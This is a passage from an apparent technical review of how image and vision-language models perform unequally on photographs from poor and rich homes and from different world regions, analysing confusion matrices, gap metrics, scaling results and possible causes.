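Recall is 70% in both groups, so comparing accuracy would show no gap. In nearly all the errors for rich homes, though, the model mistakes the stove for something similar. An app that sorts photographs by room would still put 98% of the rich homes' stoves in the kitchen, compared with 78% of the poor homes'. Labelling a stove as rubbish also gives a family more reason to complain than labelling it as an oven.

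A researcher can compare two such matrices by normalising both by row and subtracting one from the other, cell by cell. Half the sum of the absolute differences in a row measures how far apart the groups are. For the stoves, this is (0 + 15 + 5 + 20) / 2 = 20 points, so 20 of every 100 answers in one group would have to change for the rows to match. The same calculation on the errors alone gives 67%, so two-thirds of one group's errors would have to move to a different label.

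Researchers can also give partial credit. If "oven" and "cooking pots" each earn half a point, the model scores 84% on rich homes and 74% on poor ones. The credits are a judgement about how much each error matters, so researchers should set them before seeing the results.

*Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* gives a real example of similar accuracy with different errors. Besides the Dollar Street photographs, Greene and colleagues labelled 887 photographs of rooms from Airbnb listings in twelve countries. GPT-4V's accuracy was 79% for the least developed countries and 82% for the most developed, a difference that could easily be chance. But 11% of its answers for the least developed countries were vague words such as "interior" or "residence", compared with 7% overall. On more than 40,000 Airbnb photographs, vague answers were again more common for less developed countries, and this time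 the trend was statistically significant.

Top-k accuracy gives a rough check for near misses without a full confusion matrix. If CLIP scored lower on African photographs mainly because it ranked a closely related label just above the right one, allowing three guesses should narrow the gap with Europe. In Buettner and colleagues' results with ViT-B/32, the gap widened slightly, from 15.4 to 16.3 points. The extra guesses helped both regions about equally, so more frequent near misses in Africa probably don't explain the difference.

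### When most of the cells are empty

A three-label matrix is easy to read, but a Dollar Street test has about 100 labels, so its matrix has about 10,000 cells, 9,900 of them for errors. The study by Gustafson and colleagues covered nearly 14,000 photographs. About 18% came from low-income homes, or roughly 25 per label. If a model got half of these low-income photographs wrong, it would make about 1,200 errors, or one for every eight error cells. Most cells would be empty, and a cell with three errors would stand out.

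Three errors are very weak evidence. If a model labels 3 of 25 stoves from poor homes as rubbish, the measured error rate is 12%, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 30%. Even if the model makes no such error on 25 stoves from rich homes, the difference could be luck. If three errors fell at random among the 50 photographs, all three would land in the same group 23% of the time. A researcher who looks through thousands of cells will find some striking differences even if the model treats the groups the same.

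Averages over a whole region are more reliable but can still be imprecise. *Polytropos* (2026) reports how often a model named the right culture for museum objects. Its intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the sample at random and recalculates the score. Accuracy for the Americas was 25%, with an interval from 17% to 33%. An interval for one cell of a large matrix would usually be much wider relative to the cell's rate.

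Merging related labels helps most. If the researcher sorts 100 labels into ten groups of similar size, such as cooking, sleeping and washing, each row has about 250 low-income photographs instead of 25, and the interval around a 12% error rate shrinks to between 8% and 17%. But merging also hides errors within a group. In the stove example, merging "stove", "oven" and "cooking pots" would raise accuracy to 98% in rich homes and 78% in poor ones, creating a 20-point gap where there was none before. The grouping therefore has to be the same for all homes, and the researcher should fix it in advance.

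Researchers can also test only a few confusions that they name in advance, such as whether a model mistakes stoves for rubbish more often in poor homes. With ten planned comparisons, a significance level of 0.5% for each keeps the chance of any false alarm below about 5%. A researcher with no predictions can look for patterns in half of the homes and test them in the other half. Splitting by home prevents photographs from the same kitchen from appearing in both halves.

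None of this corrects the labels, so a high count of "refrigerators" that the model called pots may still reflect the answer key.

### Which way the errors run

Nobody appears to have published separate confusion matrices of household objects for different income groups or regions. Most of the evidence on which wrong labels models choose comes from landmarks, food and museum objects, and it only partly supports the idea that models mistake non-Western things for Western ones.

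The best-known example is from *No Filter*, in which Pouget and colleagues had SigLIP models choose among the names of 884 landmarks in 84 countries. A model trained only on English texts mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada, and São Paulo's cathedral for the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal. A model trained on texts in many languages got both right. The team writes that English-only models tend to confuse landmarks with similar ones in English-speaking countries.

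These two photographs illustrate the claim but can't establish it. The English-only models were right on about 44% of 1,542 photographs, so each made about 870 errors, and Pouget and colleagues do not count how many of those wrong guesses were landmarks in English-speaking countries. That count would also need a baseline, because if 30% of the landmarks on the list were in English-speaking countries, about 30% of random wrong guesses would be too. This would be a good confusion to test in advance, because it needs only two groups of labels instead of a matrix with 884 rows.

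In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2026) tested whether a misleading clue steers models' wrong answers toward a particular country. They collected pictures of 243 dishes, traditional garments and musical instruments, and asked models to name each item and its country of origin. They pasted a small flag or landmark from another country into a corner of the picture, or had an image generator place the item in a new scene with the same clue. For each model, they calculated the distraction likelihood, which is the share of wrong country answers that named the clue's country.

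The table gives results for pasted flags, from the supplement to *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*. The last column gives the distraction likelihood with a distant country's flag.

| Model | Country correct, no flag | With a distant country's flag | With a nearby country's flag | Wrong answers naming the distant country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7% | 64.5% | 49.8% | 33.3% |
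| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 63.4% | 51.7% | 35.1% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 55.0% | 31.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9% | 10.4% | 8.1% | 94.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 21.0% | 8.5% | 7.6% | 50.3% |

Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B were about equally accurate when the picture included a distant country's flag, but they made very different errors. Qwen's wrong answers almost always named the flag's country, while half of InternVL's named some other country. Average accuracy hides this difference, which matters to anyone trying to fix the models.

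The flags also made it harder for models to name the item. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, accuracy on names fell from 56.4% to 44.5% with a nearby country's flag. Landmarks distracted the models less than flags did. Irawan and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought no significant benefit, but it seems to have helped GPT-5 in their tests, where a nearby country's flag lowered its accuracy at identifying countries by 28 points with minimal reasoning and 17 with high reasoning.

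Distraction likelihood is easiest to interpret when the flag is from a distant country. A model that gets a Laotian dish wrong may well answer "Thailand" without seeing a Thai flag, so some wrong answers would match a nearby country's flag by coincidence. Accuracy fell further with the generated scenes than with the pasted clues, but the pasted clues are more reliable evidence because an image generator may change the dish as well as its surroundings.

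Among GPT-5's wrong answers that did not follow the clue, 9.1% were India, 6.7% were China and 3.0% were Japan. An even spread over the 57 countries in the test would give each about 1.8%. India and China were also among the three most common wrong answers for every other model. Irawan and colleagues suspect that pictures from these countries are more common in the training data.

*World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) includes confusion matrices, shown as heatmaps of the true country against the predicted country for dishes from 30 countries. On a plain white background, the ten models often assigned African and Asian dishes to India or China, and European and North American dishes to the United States. Kim and colleagues describe this as a bias towards "high-resource (WEIRD)" countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), although India and China are not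 Western, even if they may have plenty of training data. When the team placed the same dishes in front of street scenes or landmarks, the errors clustered instead around countries such as Mexico and Japan. Which wrong answers a model gives can therefore depend on the background, and this is a concern for Dollar Street because the surroundings in its images differ with income.

Models can also mistake Western objects for non-Western ones. *Pothen* (2026) describes an American butter dish that one model called European, another Japanese and a third Chinese, apparently because of its style. In *Polytropos*, models identified the culture of 80% of East Asian objects but only 55% of European ones. *The Sonar Moment* (2026), which asked models to guess where sound recordings were made, found errors in the other direction. Its row-normalised confusion matrix by continent shows that one model, Qwen3-Omni,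 placed many recordings from other continents in North America. The direction of the errors seems to depend on the model and the material, so researchers have to measure it for household objects too.

For household income, the only direct evidence on the direction of errors is about rooms. *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* found that the older classifiers gave insulting labels more often to poorer families' homes. Among families with the same income, the odds of such a label were about 4.5 times as high in the least developed countries as in the most developed ones. GPT-4V gave insulting labels to 3% of the Dollar Street photographs from the least developed countries and to none from the most developed.

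## How large the gap is and whether newer models have narrowed it

Since 2019, researchers have tested more than a hundred models on Dollar Street and GeoDE, and the best scores for poor homes and for Africa have risen. It is less clear whether the gap has narrowed, because the same scores can show it narrowing or widening depending on how researchers compare them.

### Five ways to state a gap

Suppose an older model correctly identifies 60% of photographs from poor homes and 90% of those from rich homes, and a newer model reaches 78% and 96%. In the table, P is accuracy on photographs from poor homes and R is accuracy on those from rich homes. The slope is based on typical incomes of $100 and $3,200 a month, which are five doublings apart.

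| Measure | Formula | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | R − P | 30 points | 18 points |
| Relative drop in accuracy | (R − P) / R | 33% | 19% |
| Ratio of error rates | (1 − P) / (1 − R) | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Worst-group accuracy | P | 60% | 78% |
| Slope on log income | (R − P) / doublings | 6.0 points per doubling | 3.6 points per doubling |

Four of the measures improve, but the ratio of error rates gets worse. The newer model makes 22 errors per 100 photographs from poor homes, down from 40, and 4 per 100 from rich homes, down from 10. The difference between the two error rates shrinks because the drop of 18 for poor homes is larger than the drop of 6 for rich ones. The ratio rises because errors fall by only 45% for poor homes, compared with 60% for rich ones.

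Both results are valid. The difference is the number of extra errors per 100 photographs, which matters most if every error does about the same harm. The ratio measures how much more often the model fails poor families than rich ones. Worst-group accuracy doesn't compare groups, but it is the only one of the five measures that a developer can't improve by making the model less accurate on photographs from rich homes.

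Researchers calculate the slope by fitting a line to the results for individual homes, so they don't have to decide whether a home with an income of $150 a month is "poor" or "medium". But a straight line assumes that every doubling of income adds the same number of points, and CLIP's similarity scores stop rising at the up-mid quartile.

With more than two groups, researchers often report the difference between the best and the worst, which chance inflates. If a model were equally accurate in all six GeoDE regions, at 95%, the best and worst measured scores would still differ by about 0.8 points on average. (This assumes a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same contributor.)

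### Why gaps are small at both ends of the scale

A model that gets almost everything wrong or almost everything right can't have a large gap in percentage points between rich and poor homes. The odds ratio makes this easier to see. It is the odds of a correct answer (accuracy divided by the error rate) in rich homes, divided by the same odds in poor homes. If the odds ratio stays at 4 while a model improves, the gap in points first widens and then narrows. When accuracy is 5% in poor homes, it is 17% in rich homes, a gap of 12 points. When it is 33% in poor homes, it is 66% in rich homes, a gap of 33 points. When it is 90% in poor homes, it is 97% in rich homes, a gap of 7 points.

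As models improve from a very low starting point, the gap in percentage points will normally widen and then narrow, even if images from rich homes keep the same advantage in odds. The same process may therefore produce both a wider gap among weak models and a narrower one among strong models.

### Better classifiers with wider gaps

The best-known evidence that progress makes the gap worse comes from Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* They tested 98 models, from small ImageNet classifiers to large versions of CLIP. Each extra point of ImageNet accuracy went with a gain of about half a point on Dollar Street's household photographs, compared with 1.4 points on three other standard tests, which consist of sketches, artistic renditions, and objects in unusual positions.

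On Dollar Street, accuracy also rose almost twice as fast for European photographs as for African ones, so the gap between the two regions more than tripled between the weakest models and the best. On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates across regions, and a model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict the size of its regional gap.

The tripling depends heavily on the weakest models. ResNets, a family of classifiers dating from 2015, had an average gap of 14.5 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 points on GeoDE. The best CLIP model's gaps were wider, at 17.0 and 6.5 points, but far less than three times as large.

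Accuracy was also low enough that the gap in percentage points could widen even if every region improved by the same proportion. One vision transformer in the study scored 23.5% on Dollar Street, with a gap of 17.1 points between Europe and Africa. Africa had the lowest score, so its accuracy must have been below 23.5%, and Europe's must have been at least 1.7 times as high.

Wrong labels may have contributed to the difference in improvement rates, because they shrink every measured gain in accuracy. If 30% of labels were wrong in Africa and 5% in Europe, accuracy would appear to improve 1.36 times as fast in Europe even if the true rates were equal. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because more than half of the African labels would have to be wrong to produce a twofold difference.

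Income may also explain why models appear to improve faster in some regions. In Gustafson and colleagues' count, low-income homes supply more than half of the African photographs and none of the European ones, so a model that improved faster in richer homes everywhere would also appear to improve faster in Europe. Only GeoDE has roughly balanced numbers of photographs per region, although Richards and colleagues write that both datasets do.

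They found two hopeful exceptions. A mid-sized version of DINOv2 had a gap of only 2.5 points on GeoDE, the smallest of all 98 models, though its gap on Dollar Street was still large. The team also retrained only the last layer of the vision transformer on part of Dollar Street. Accuracy on the rest rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the regional gap fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. Much of this improvement may come from learning how Dollar Street uses its labels, and the results would be inflated if the training and test photographs came from the same homes. The results on GeoDE are more convincing because its photographs were not used in retraining. Accuracy there rose from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

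In September 2026, *STAMP* repeated part of this comparison for income. It scored 27 ImageNet classifiers on how consistently they respond to different pictures of the same thing. The scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on Dollar Street. Classifiers with higher scores also tended to have wider income gaps in points (a correlation of 0.75).

The relative gap did not widen, and the evidence slightly favours a narrowing. The gap's correlation with the score was −0.38, so better classifiers tended to have smaller relative gaps. The paper reports this result as not significant and describes the relative gap as stable, but with 27 models a correlation of about that size is right at the usual threshold for significance.

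The study is new, but its classifiers use designs published between about 2015 and 2023, and none is a vision-language model. It compares models by quality rather than age.

### Three generations of image encoders

Meta has published the most consistent record over time, because its researchers used Goyal and colleagues' home-by-home method to score three image encoders, SEERv2 (2022), DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025). All three learned from images without text, so they are not vision-language models, though they are related to them.

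The accuracies below come from Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*. The last three columns follow from them.

| Encoder | Low income | Medium income | High income | Difference, high − low | Relative drop | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 78.5% | 86.6% | 26.9 points | 31.1% | 3.0 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.5% | 23.1 points | 25.5% | 3.4 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 21.3 points | 23.4% | 3.3 |

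| Encoder | Africa | Europe | Difference | Relative drop | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 65.9% | 85.6% | 19.7 points | 23.0% | 2.4 |
| DINOv2 | 74.0% | 89.7% | 15.7 points | 17.5% | 2.5 |
| DINOv3 | 76.7% | 90.7% | 14.0 points | 15.4% | 2.5 |

DINOv3 makes about 30 errors per 100 photographs from low-income homes, ten fewer than SEERv2. The gap has also narrowed with each encoder, both in points and as a relative drop. But errors fell at least as fast in proportion elsewhere, so photographs from low-income homes still produce errors more than three times as often as those from high-income homes. The odds ratio for income was 4.4 for SEERv2, 4.6 for DINOv2 and 4.4 for DINOv3, which is consistent with the gap in points shrinking mainly because scores moved closer to 100%.

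Most of the narrowing came between SEERv2 and DINOv2. DINOv3 has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), compared with DINOv2's 1.1 billion, but its income gap is only 1.8 points smaller. The tables give no margins of error. The encoders were tested on the same homes, so an unlucky choice of homes would affect them all similarly. But the low- and high-income groups contain only 62 and 50 homes, so the 1.8-point difference could still be due to chance.

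DINOv3's results for medium-income and high-income homes differ by 5.2 points, and Siméoni and colleagues describe them as comparable. However, the model makes nearly 60% more errors for medium-income homes than for high-income ones.

The regional gap largely follows from the income gap. If DINOv3's accuracy depended only on the income bucket, the mix of homes that Goyal and colleagues counted in each region would give:

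Africa: (37 × 69.6 + 23 × 85.7 + 3 × 90.9) / 63 = 76.5%

Europe: (17 × 85.7 + 17 × 90.9) / 34 = 88.3%

The actual scores are 76.7% for Africa and 90.7% for Europe, so a calculation using only income groups reproduces 11.8 points of the 14.0-point gap. The same calculation leaves 5.0 points unexplained for SEERv2, 3.1 for DINOv2 and 2.2 for DINOv3. This doesn't prove that region hardly matters, since most of the low-income homes are African.

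### Two different figures for DINOv2

*DINOv2* and *DINOv3* report the same accuracies for the DINOv2 model, but *DINOv2* gives the drop from Europe to Africa as 25.7%, while *DINOv3* gives it as just over 17%.

The later figure is right. A fall from 89.7% to 74.0% is 15.7 points, or 17.5% of the European score. No standard comparison of the two scores gives 25.7%, which differs from 15.7 by one digit and is probably a typo.

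That explanation doesn't work for the earlier paper's other figure, a 31.7% difference between high- and low-income households. The paper's table gives a gap of 23.1 points, which is 25.5% of the high-income score or 34.3% of the low-income one. Both figures may instead come from an earlier version of the results. Whatever the cause, 23.1 points is the number to use for DINOv2's income gap.

The *DINOv3* text has a smaller problem. It says the relative difference fell from "more than 17%" to "over 14%". The table gives DINOv3 a difference of 14.0 points and a relative drop of 15.4%, so the text seems to compare a relative figure for the old encoder with a difference in points for the new one. The relative difference fell from 17.5% to 15.4%, about two-thirds of the improvement the text suggests. The reported 23% drop between high- and low-income homes is a relative figure and matches the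 table.

### One hundred billion image-text pairs

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* tests more directly whether extra training data closes the gap. The Google DeepMind team trained SigLIP models in three sizes on 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion different image-text pairs from the web, in many languages and without filtering for quality. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so those with the smallest collection processed each pair about a hundred times. Models of the same size therefore used the same amount of computation and differed only in the variety of their training data.

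The team then measured top-1 accuracy on about 21,000 Dollar Street photographs, divided into income quartiles.

| Model size | Different pairs | Poorest quartile | Richest quartile | Difference | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 billion | 29.4% | 62.0% | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| Base | 100 billion | 32.0% | 61.0% | 29.0 points | 1.7 |
| Large | 1 billion | 33.7% | 63.4% | 29.7 points | 1.8 |
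| Large | 100 billion | 33.7% | 64.1% | 30.4 points | 1.8 |
| Huge | 1 billion | 32.3% | 64.5% | 32.2 points | 1.9 |
| Huge | 100 billion | 34.1% | 66.1% | 32.1 points | 1.9 |

The team concludes that scaling to 100 billion image-text pairs reduces the disparity between groups, but on Dollar Street the gap narrowed only for the smallest model. About a quarter of that narrowing came from lower accuracy on images from the richest homes. The gap widened slightly for the middle model and stayed the same for the largest. Training on a hundred times as many distinct pairs did not raise the middle model's accuracy on images from the poorest homes.

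Larger models did not narrow the gap either. With 100 billion training pairs, the largest model scored 2.1 points higher than the smallest in the poorest quartile and 5.1 points higher in the richest. The final gap was 32.1 points, almost the same as the 32.5 points Pouget and colleagues found a year earlier for a SigLIP model trained on English texts.

Most of the rise in accuracy with income occurs across the lower three quartiles. In the largest model with the most data, accuracy is 34.1% in the poorest quartile, then 48.2%, 62.2% and 66.1% in successively richer ones. If typical incomes in the two middle quartiles are near $370 and $1,170, halfway between their limits on a logarithmic scale, accuracy rises about 8.4 points per doubling of income between them, compared with 8.1 with 1 billion pairs. Accuracy rises only 3.9 points from the third quartile to the richest, so a single straight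 line would describe these results badly.

The paper's main result is that extra data improves scores on tests of "cultural diversity" much more than scores on standard tests. But the largest gains were in guessing where a photograph was taken, after seeing ten examples from each place. On Dollar Street, the middle model's accuracy at this task rose from 35.9% with 10 billion pairs to 41.7% with 100 billion. Its accuracy at naming the objects did not improve with the same increase in data, going from 51.9% to 51.0%.

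SigLIP and the DINO encoders do not answer in free text, so their results may not carry over to chatbots. The Google DeepMind team connected its middle-sized image encoders to PaliGemma, a generative model, and found no consistent benefit from the larger collections, but it grouped these results by type of task, not by household. For generative models, the clearest comparison is still GPT-4V's 48-point difference between rooms in the least and most developed countries, where error rates differed by a factor of 6.3. GPT-4V dates from 2023, however, so this result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

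### GeoDE near its ceiling

The same SigLIP models have a much smaller accuracy gap on GeoDE. The largest one, trained on 100 billion pairs, correctly identifies 93.6% of African photographs and 96.3% of European ones. That is a difference of 2.7 points, down from 7.1 for CLIP in 2023. But the ratio of African to European error rates has risen from 1.5 to 1.7, as in the invented example, because errors fell by more than two thirds on African photographs and by an even larger proportion on European ones.

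Accuracy on GeoDE is now so high that the benchmark no longer separates models well. The gap for the largest SigLIP model was 3.6 points when trained on 1 billion pairs, 3.0 on 10 billion and 2.7 on 100 billion. The last drop, of 0.3 points, could easily be due to chance. For the two smaller models, the gap widened between 1 and 10 billion pairs, then narrowed.

Label errors also matter more when accuracy is close to 100%. If 2% of GeoDE's labels were wrong in every region and each one counted as an error for the model, its real error rates would be about 4.4% for Africa and 1.8% for Europe, and their ratio would be 2.5 instead of 1.7. If the wrong labels were mostly on African photographs, the real gap could instead be close to zero. Each region has roughly 10,300 photographs, so the model makes about 660 errors on African photographs and 390 on European ones. One person could check all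 of these errors, which would now be more informative than testing another model.

Dollar Street seems to have a much lower ceiling. The Google DeepMind team fitted a curve to each model's error rate as training went on:

error = αx^(−c) + ε

Here x is the amount of training, α and c describe how fast the errors fall, and ε is the error rate that would remain after unlimited training. For the largest model, ε on GeoDE is between 3.3% and 3.5%. On Dollar Street it is about 44%, whichever of the three collections the model was trained on.

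An extrapolation like this applies only to models of the same design and size, and a better design might exceed the limit. But a limit of 56% accuracy on photographs of household objects suggests that part of the problem is in the test. Overlapping labels alone could not explain the limit, since 88% of the photographs would need a second good label for a perfect model to score only 56%. Overlaps, labels that state only an object's use, and real failures of recognition probably all contribute. Until researchers can tell how much each matters in each income group, Dollar Street's persistent 30-point gap is weaker evidence about the models than it appears to be.

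### Test photographs in the training data

Dollar Street's photographs have been on a public website for years, often next to the name of the object. A model trained on web images may have seen some of them with those names, and would then score better on them than on new photographs from similar homes.

If a model has memorised a share m of the test photographs in every group and always gets those right, its measured accuracy is:

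measured accuracy = m + (1 − m) × a

where a is its accuracy on photographs it has not seen. With a at 60% in poor homes and 90% in rich ones, memorising 20% of the photographs would raise the scores to 68% and 92%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 24 without any improvement in recognition. The ratio of error rates would stay at 4, because memorising removes the same share of errors from both groups.

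Wrong labels have the opposite effect. If they cause the same share of correct answers to be marked wrong in both groups, the relative drop in accuracy stays the same and the ratio of error rates moves towards 1. The ratio of error rates is therefore more reliable when a researcher suspects leaked photographs, and the relative drop is more reliable when they suspect wrong labels. Neither is reliable if the problem is more common in one group than in the other.

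The DINOv2 team used a copy-detection system to remove near-duplicates of test images from its training data, for every benchmark it used. DINOv2 also learned without text, so any test photograph that remained would not have come with its label. The Google DeepMind team removed training images belonging to any of more than 90 common test sets. If these sets include Dollar Street and GeoDE, leaked copies probably had little effect on the team's results.

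However, copy detection doesn't catch a different photograph of the same kitchen, and a typical Dollar Street home supplies photographs for more than a hundred topics. GeoDE's contributors took new photographs, which the team published in 2023, two years after OpenAI released CLIP, so CLIP cannot have trained on them, but newer models could have. Some of the fall in GeoDE's regional gap from 7.1 points to 2.7 could therefore come from photographs that leaked into training data, although equal leakage from both regions could not explain the rise in the ratio of error rates.

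## What causes the gap

If a gap remains after researchers improve the labels, enlarge the groups and weight every object equally, it still needs an explanation. The fifth premise is that the model and its training cause it. Most researchers agree, and they usually blame training data with too few pictures from poor homes. But objects in poor homes might also look more varied, or the photographs might be harder for anyone to make out.

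### How to tell the explanations apart

A model trained on thousands of pictures of steel stoves and a handful of pictures of clay ones will probably be worse at recognizing clay stoves. Training it on more pictures of clay stoves should fix this.

Variety is harder to fix. Suppose most rich families own one of three kinds of stove, while poor families cook on thirty arrangements of clay, stones and scrap metal. Even if the training data contained equal numbers of stoves from rich and poor homes, the model would have a tenth as many examples of each kind from the poor homes.

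New training data may not help much if the photographs are dark, cluttered or badly framed, because they may not contain enough information to identify the object.

The explanations make different predictions.

| Test | Too few training pictures from poor homes | More varied objects in poor homes | Harder photographs from poor homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on equal numbers of pictures from rich and poor homes | Gap closes | Gap narrows but remains | Gap mostly remains |
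| Photograph the same objects again in good light | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap closes |
| Show the photographs to people who know such homes | Little or no human gap | Little or no human gap | People show a gap too |

All three explanations may be partly right, so researchers need to measure how much each contributes.

### People looking at the same photographs

Human accuracy on the same images would help most to explain the gap, but no published study appears to report it by household income. The annotators for DeVries and colleagues saw the label and never had to recognise the object, so their work isn't a human baseline.

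*Perception of Visual Content* (Pratama, Fan and Demartini, 2024) is the closest study. It paid crowd workers to describe 1,886 Dollar Street images in eight categories, including kitchens, front doors and hand washing. Three workers looked at each image and entered five to ten tags. The study compared these tags with captions and object names from two models, and tested how well each kind of description predicted the home's region and income. It did not check whether the workers recognised what the photograph was supposed to show.

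Counting how often the same tags name the image's category would give only a rough answer, because a worker who tags a kitchen "pots, smoke, fire" may know that it is a kitchen. The sample also excludes some of the hardest pictures, since Pratama and colleagues kept only images in which an object detector had found something with at least 50% confidence. But a proper test would be affordable. The workers cost $373 in total, or about 20 cents per image, so at that rate the nearly 14,000 photographs that Gustafson and colleagues annotated would cost less than $3,000.

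Such a test would need two groups of people, because viewers from rich cities may be no better than the model at recognizing a clay stove.

| Viewer | Poor homes | Rich homes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| People from rich homes | 75% | 96% | 21 |
| People from homes like the poor ones | 88% | 94% | 6 |

The 6-point gap among people who know poor homes would be a reasonable estimate of how much harder the photographs are, though it would also include any wrong labels, which count against people as well as models. The gap is 15 points wider among people from rich homes, probably because the objects are unfamiliar to them. The remaining 9 points of the model's gap are specific to the model. This subtraction is only approximate, because gaps shrink as scores approach 100%.

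### Whether the photographs are harder

Gustafson and colleagues tested image quality as a possible cause by correlating each model's top-5 accuracy with the photographs' resolution in dots per inch (DPI). For CLIP the correlation was −0.035, which means resolution accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in accuracy. They concluded that image quality explains very little.

Evidence about DPI rules out less than it seems to, because DPI is a setting in the image file for how densely to print the pixels. It doesn't measure how dark the room is, how far away the object is or whether something is blocking it.

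GeoDE is better evidence because Ramaswamy and colleagues asked for well-lit, uncluttered pictures. CLIP still did 7.1 points worse on pictures from Africa than on pictures from Europe, so darkness and clutter are unlikely to explain the whole regional gap. This result doesn't show whether they explain the income gap.

In *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition*, GPT-4V's accuracy on rooms differed by 48 points between the least and most developed countries on Dollar Street, but by only 3 points on Airbnb photographs. The least developed countries in the Airbnb sample were the Central African Republic, Somalia and South Sudan, which probably appear in few training pictures. If a lack of pictures from these countries were enough to cause a large gap, GPT-4V should have done much worse on their Airbnb rooms too.

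Airbnb hosts, however, take flattering pictures, and they probably have more conventional furniture than Dollar Street's poorest families, even though Greene and colleagues left out the more expensive half of the listings in each place. Harder photographs and less familiar objects could therefore each explain why the gap is large on Dollar Street but small on Airbnb.

On the same Airbnb photographs, the six older classifiers' odds of a correct answer were about 3.7 times as high in the most developed countries as in the least developed ones. GPT-4V did almost equally well everywhere, so the pictures must contain enough information to identify the rooms, and most of the older classifiers' gap must come from the classifiers themselves. A strong model can therefore partly replace the missing human baseline. Its success shows that the photographs are recognisable, although people might still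 recognise photographs that it can't.

Greene and colleagues also labelled 570 Airbnb photographs from seven counties in the United States and Puerto Rico. GPT-4V's accuracy ranged from 80% in the poorer counties to 91% in the richer ones. A shortage of training pictures from other countries can't explain this difference, although a shortage of pictures of poorer American homes could. The evidence is thin, with only about 80 photographs per county. The paper's confidence interval for the income effect (0.62 to 0.01) must also contain a misprint, because it excludes the estimate of 1.30.

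### How the objects differ

Gustafson and colleagues' annotators, who compared each photograph with three typical examples (prototypes) of its class, could choose any of 16 factors that set it apart:

- the object's pose, colour, pattern, texture, shape or subcategory
- whether it looked larger or smaller, or was only partly in view
- whether another object or a person blocked it
- the background, the presence of several objects, the style of the picture, and whether it was brighter or darker

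Annotators chose 3.2 factors per image on average, most often pose, background and pattern. Most factors were about equally common at every income level. The main exception was texture, which annotators marked on 10.2% of low-income images, 4.2% of medium-income ones and 2.0% of high-income ones.

The team then measured how strongly each factor went with CLIP's errors:

error ratio = [P(factor | error) − P(factor)] / P(factor)

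P(factor) is the share of photographs with the factor, and P(factor | error) is its share among the photographs that the model got wrong. A ratio of 0 means that the factor is equally common in both, and a ratio of 1 means that it is twice as common among the errors. Weighting the three income groups by their numbers of images, annotators marked texture on about 4.8% of all photographs. The paper reports an error ratio of 0.88, so texture must appear in about 9.0% of CLIP's errors:

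(9.0 − 4.8) / 4.8 = 0.88

For low-income homes, the error ratio for texture is 1.7, the highest of any factor. How strongly this suggests that texture explains CLIP's trouble with poor homes depends on what P(factor) means. The published figures fit if P(factor) is always the share among all photographs. They don't fit if it is the share within each income group, because the ratio for all incomes together would then have to be about twice the published 0.88. If P(factor) is the share among all photographs, texture appears in 4.8 × 2.7 = 13% of the low-income errors and 10.2% of all low-income photographs, so it is only about 1.3 times as common among the errors. The ratio is high mostly because texture is common in photographs of poor homes, whether or not CLIP gets them right.

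This limits how much of the gap texture could explain. CLIP's top-5 accuracy was 66.9% for low-income homes and 92.6% for high-income ones. Removing every low-income photograph marked for texture would raise the low-income figure to about 67.9%, closing 1 point of the 25.7-point gap. Even if P(factor) were the share of low-income photographs marked for texture, removing them would close only about 6 points.

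Another difficulty is that most of the prototypes were pictures that were already easy for a ResNet-50 classifier. Annotators mark factors to record how a photograph differs from these easy pictures, so some association between the factors and errors is built in. If the three stove prototypes had been clay, annotators might have marked texture on the steel stoves instead. The texture factor may also reflect labelling problems, since a leaf labelled "toilet paper" has an unusual texture for that label.

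Darkness and blocked views were also more common among CLIP's low-income errors than among photographs generally, with error ratios of 0.9 and 1.2. If darkness hardly varies with income, photographs from poor homes are not much darker than those from rich homes. Dim light may instead cause more errors when the object is unfamiliar. In high-income homes, errors were most associated with objects that looked too small, with a ratio of 2.8.

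Gustafson and colleagues acknowledge that associations like these are "inherently not causal". They tried one intervention, comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on texture. Accuracy on low-income photographs marked for texture rose from 25.2% to 29.3%. But the test covered only about half of the classes, leaving perhaps 100 to 200 such photographs, so the gain is between four and eight more correct answers. Because these photographs make up a tenth of the low-income group, the gain would raise the group's average by only about 0.4 percentage points.

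The annotations show that some objects look different in poor and rich homes. The explanation based on variety also depends on objects differing more from one another in poor homes than in rich ones, which none of this evidence measures directly. Researchers could test this by comparing photographs within each income group.

### Where the training pictures come from

In 2019, DeVries and colleagues proposed two causes: ImageNet and similar collections contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and the people who built them searched the web with English words. To illustrate the second cause, the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi, and got visibly different pictures of things such as weddings and spices.

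The collections that developers use now are far larger but still lopsided. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied three of them: Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions. They took English captions that mention any of 20 common things, such as a house, kitchen or road, and used a Gemini model to find place names and work out the country. They then used a classifier to discard images that didn't show the thing mentioned.

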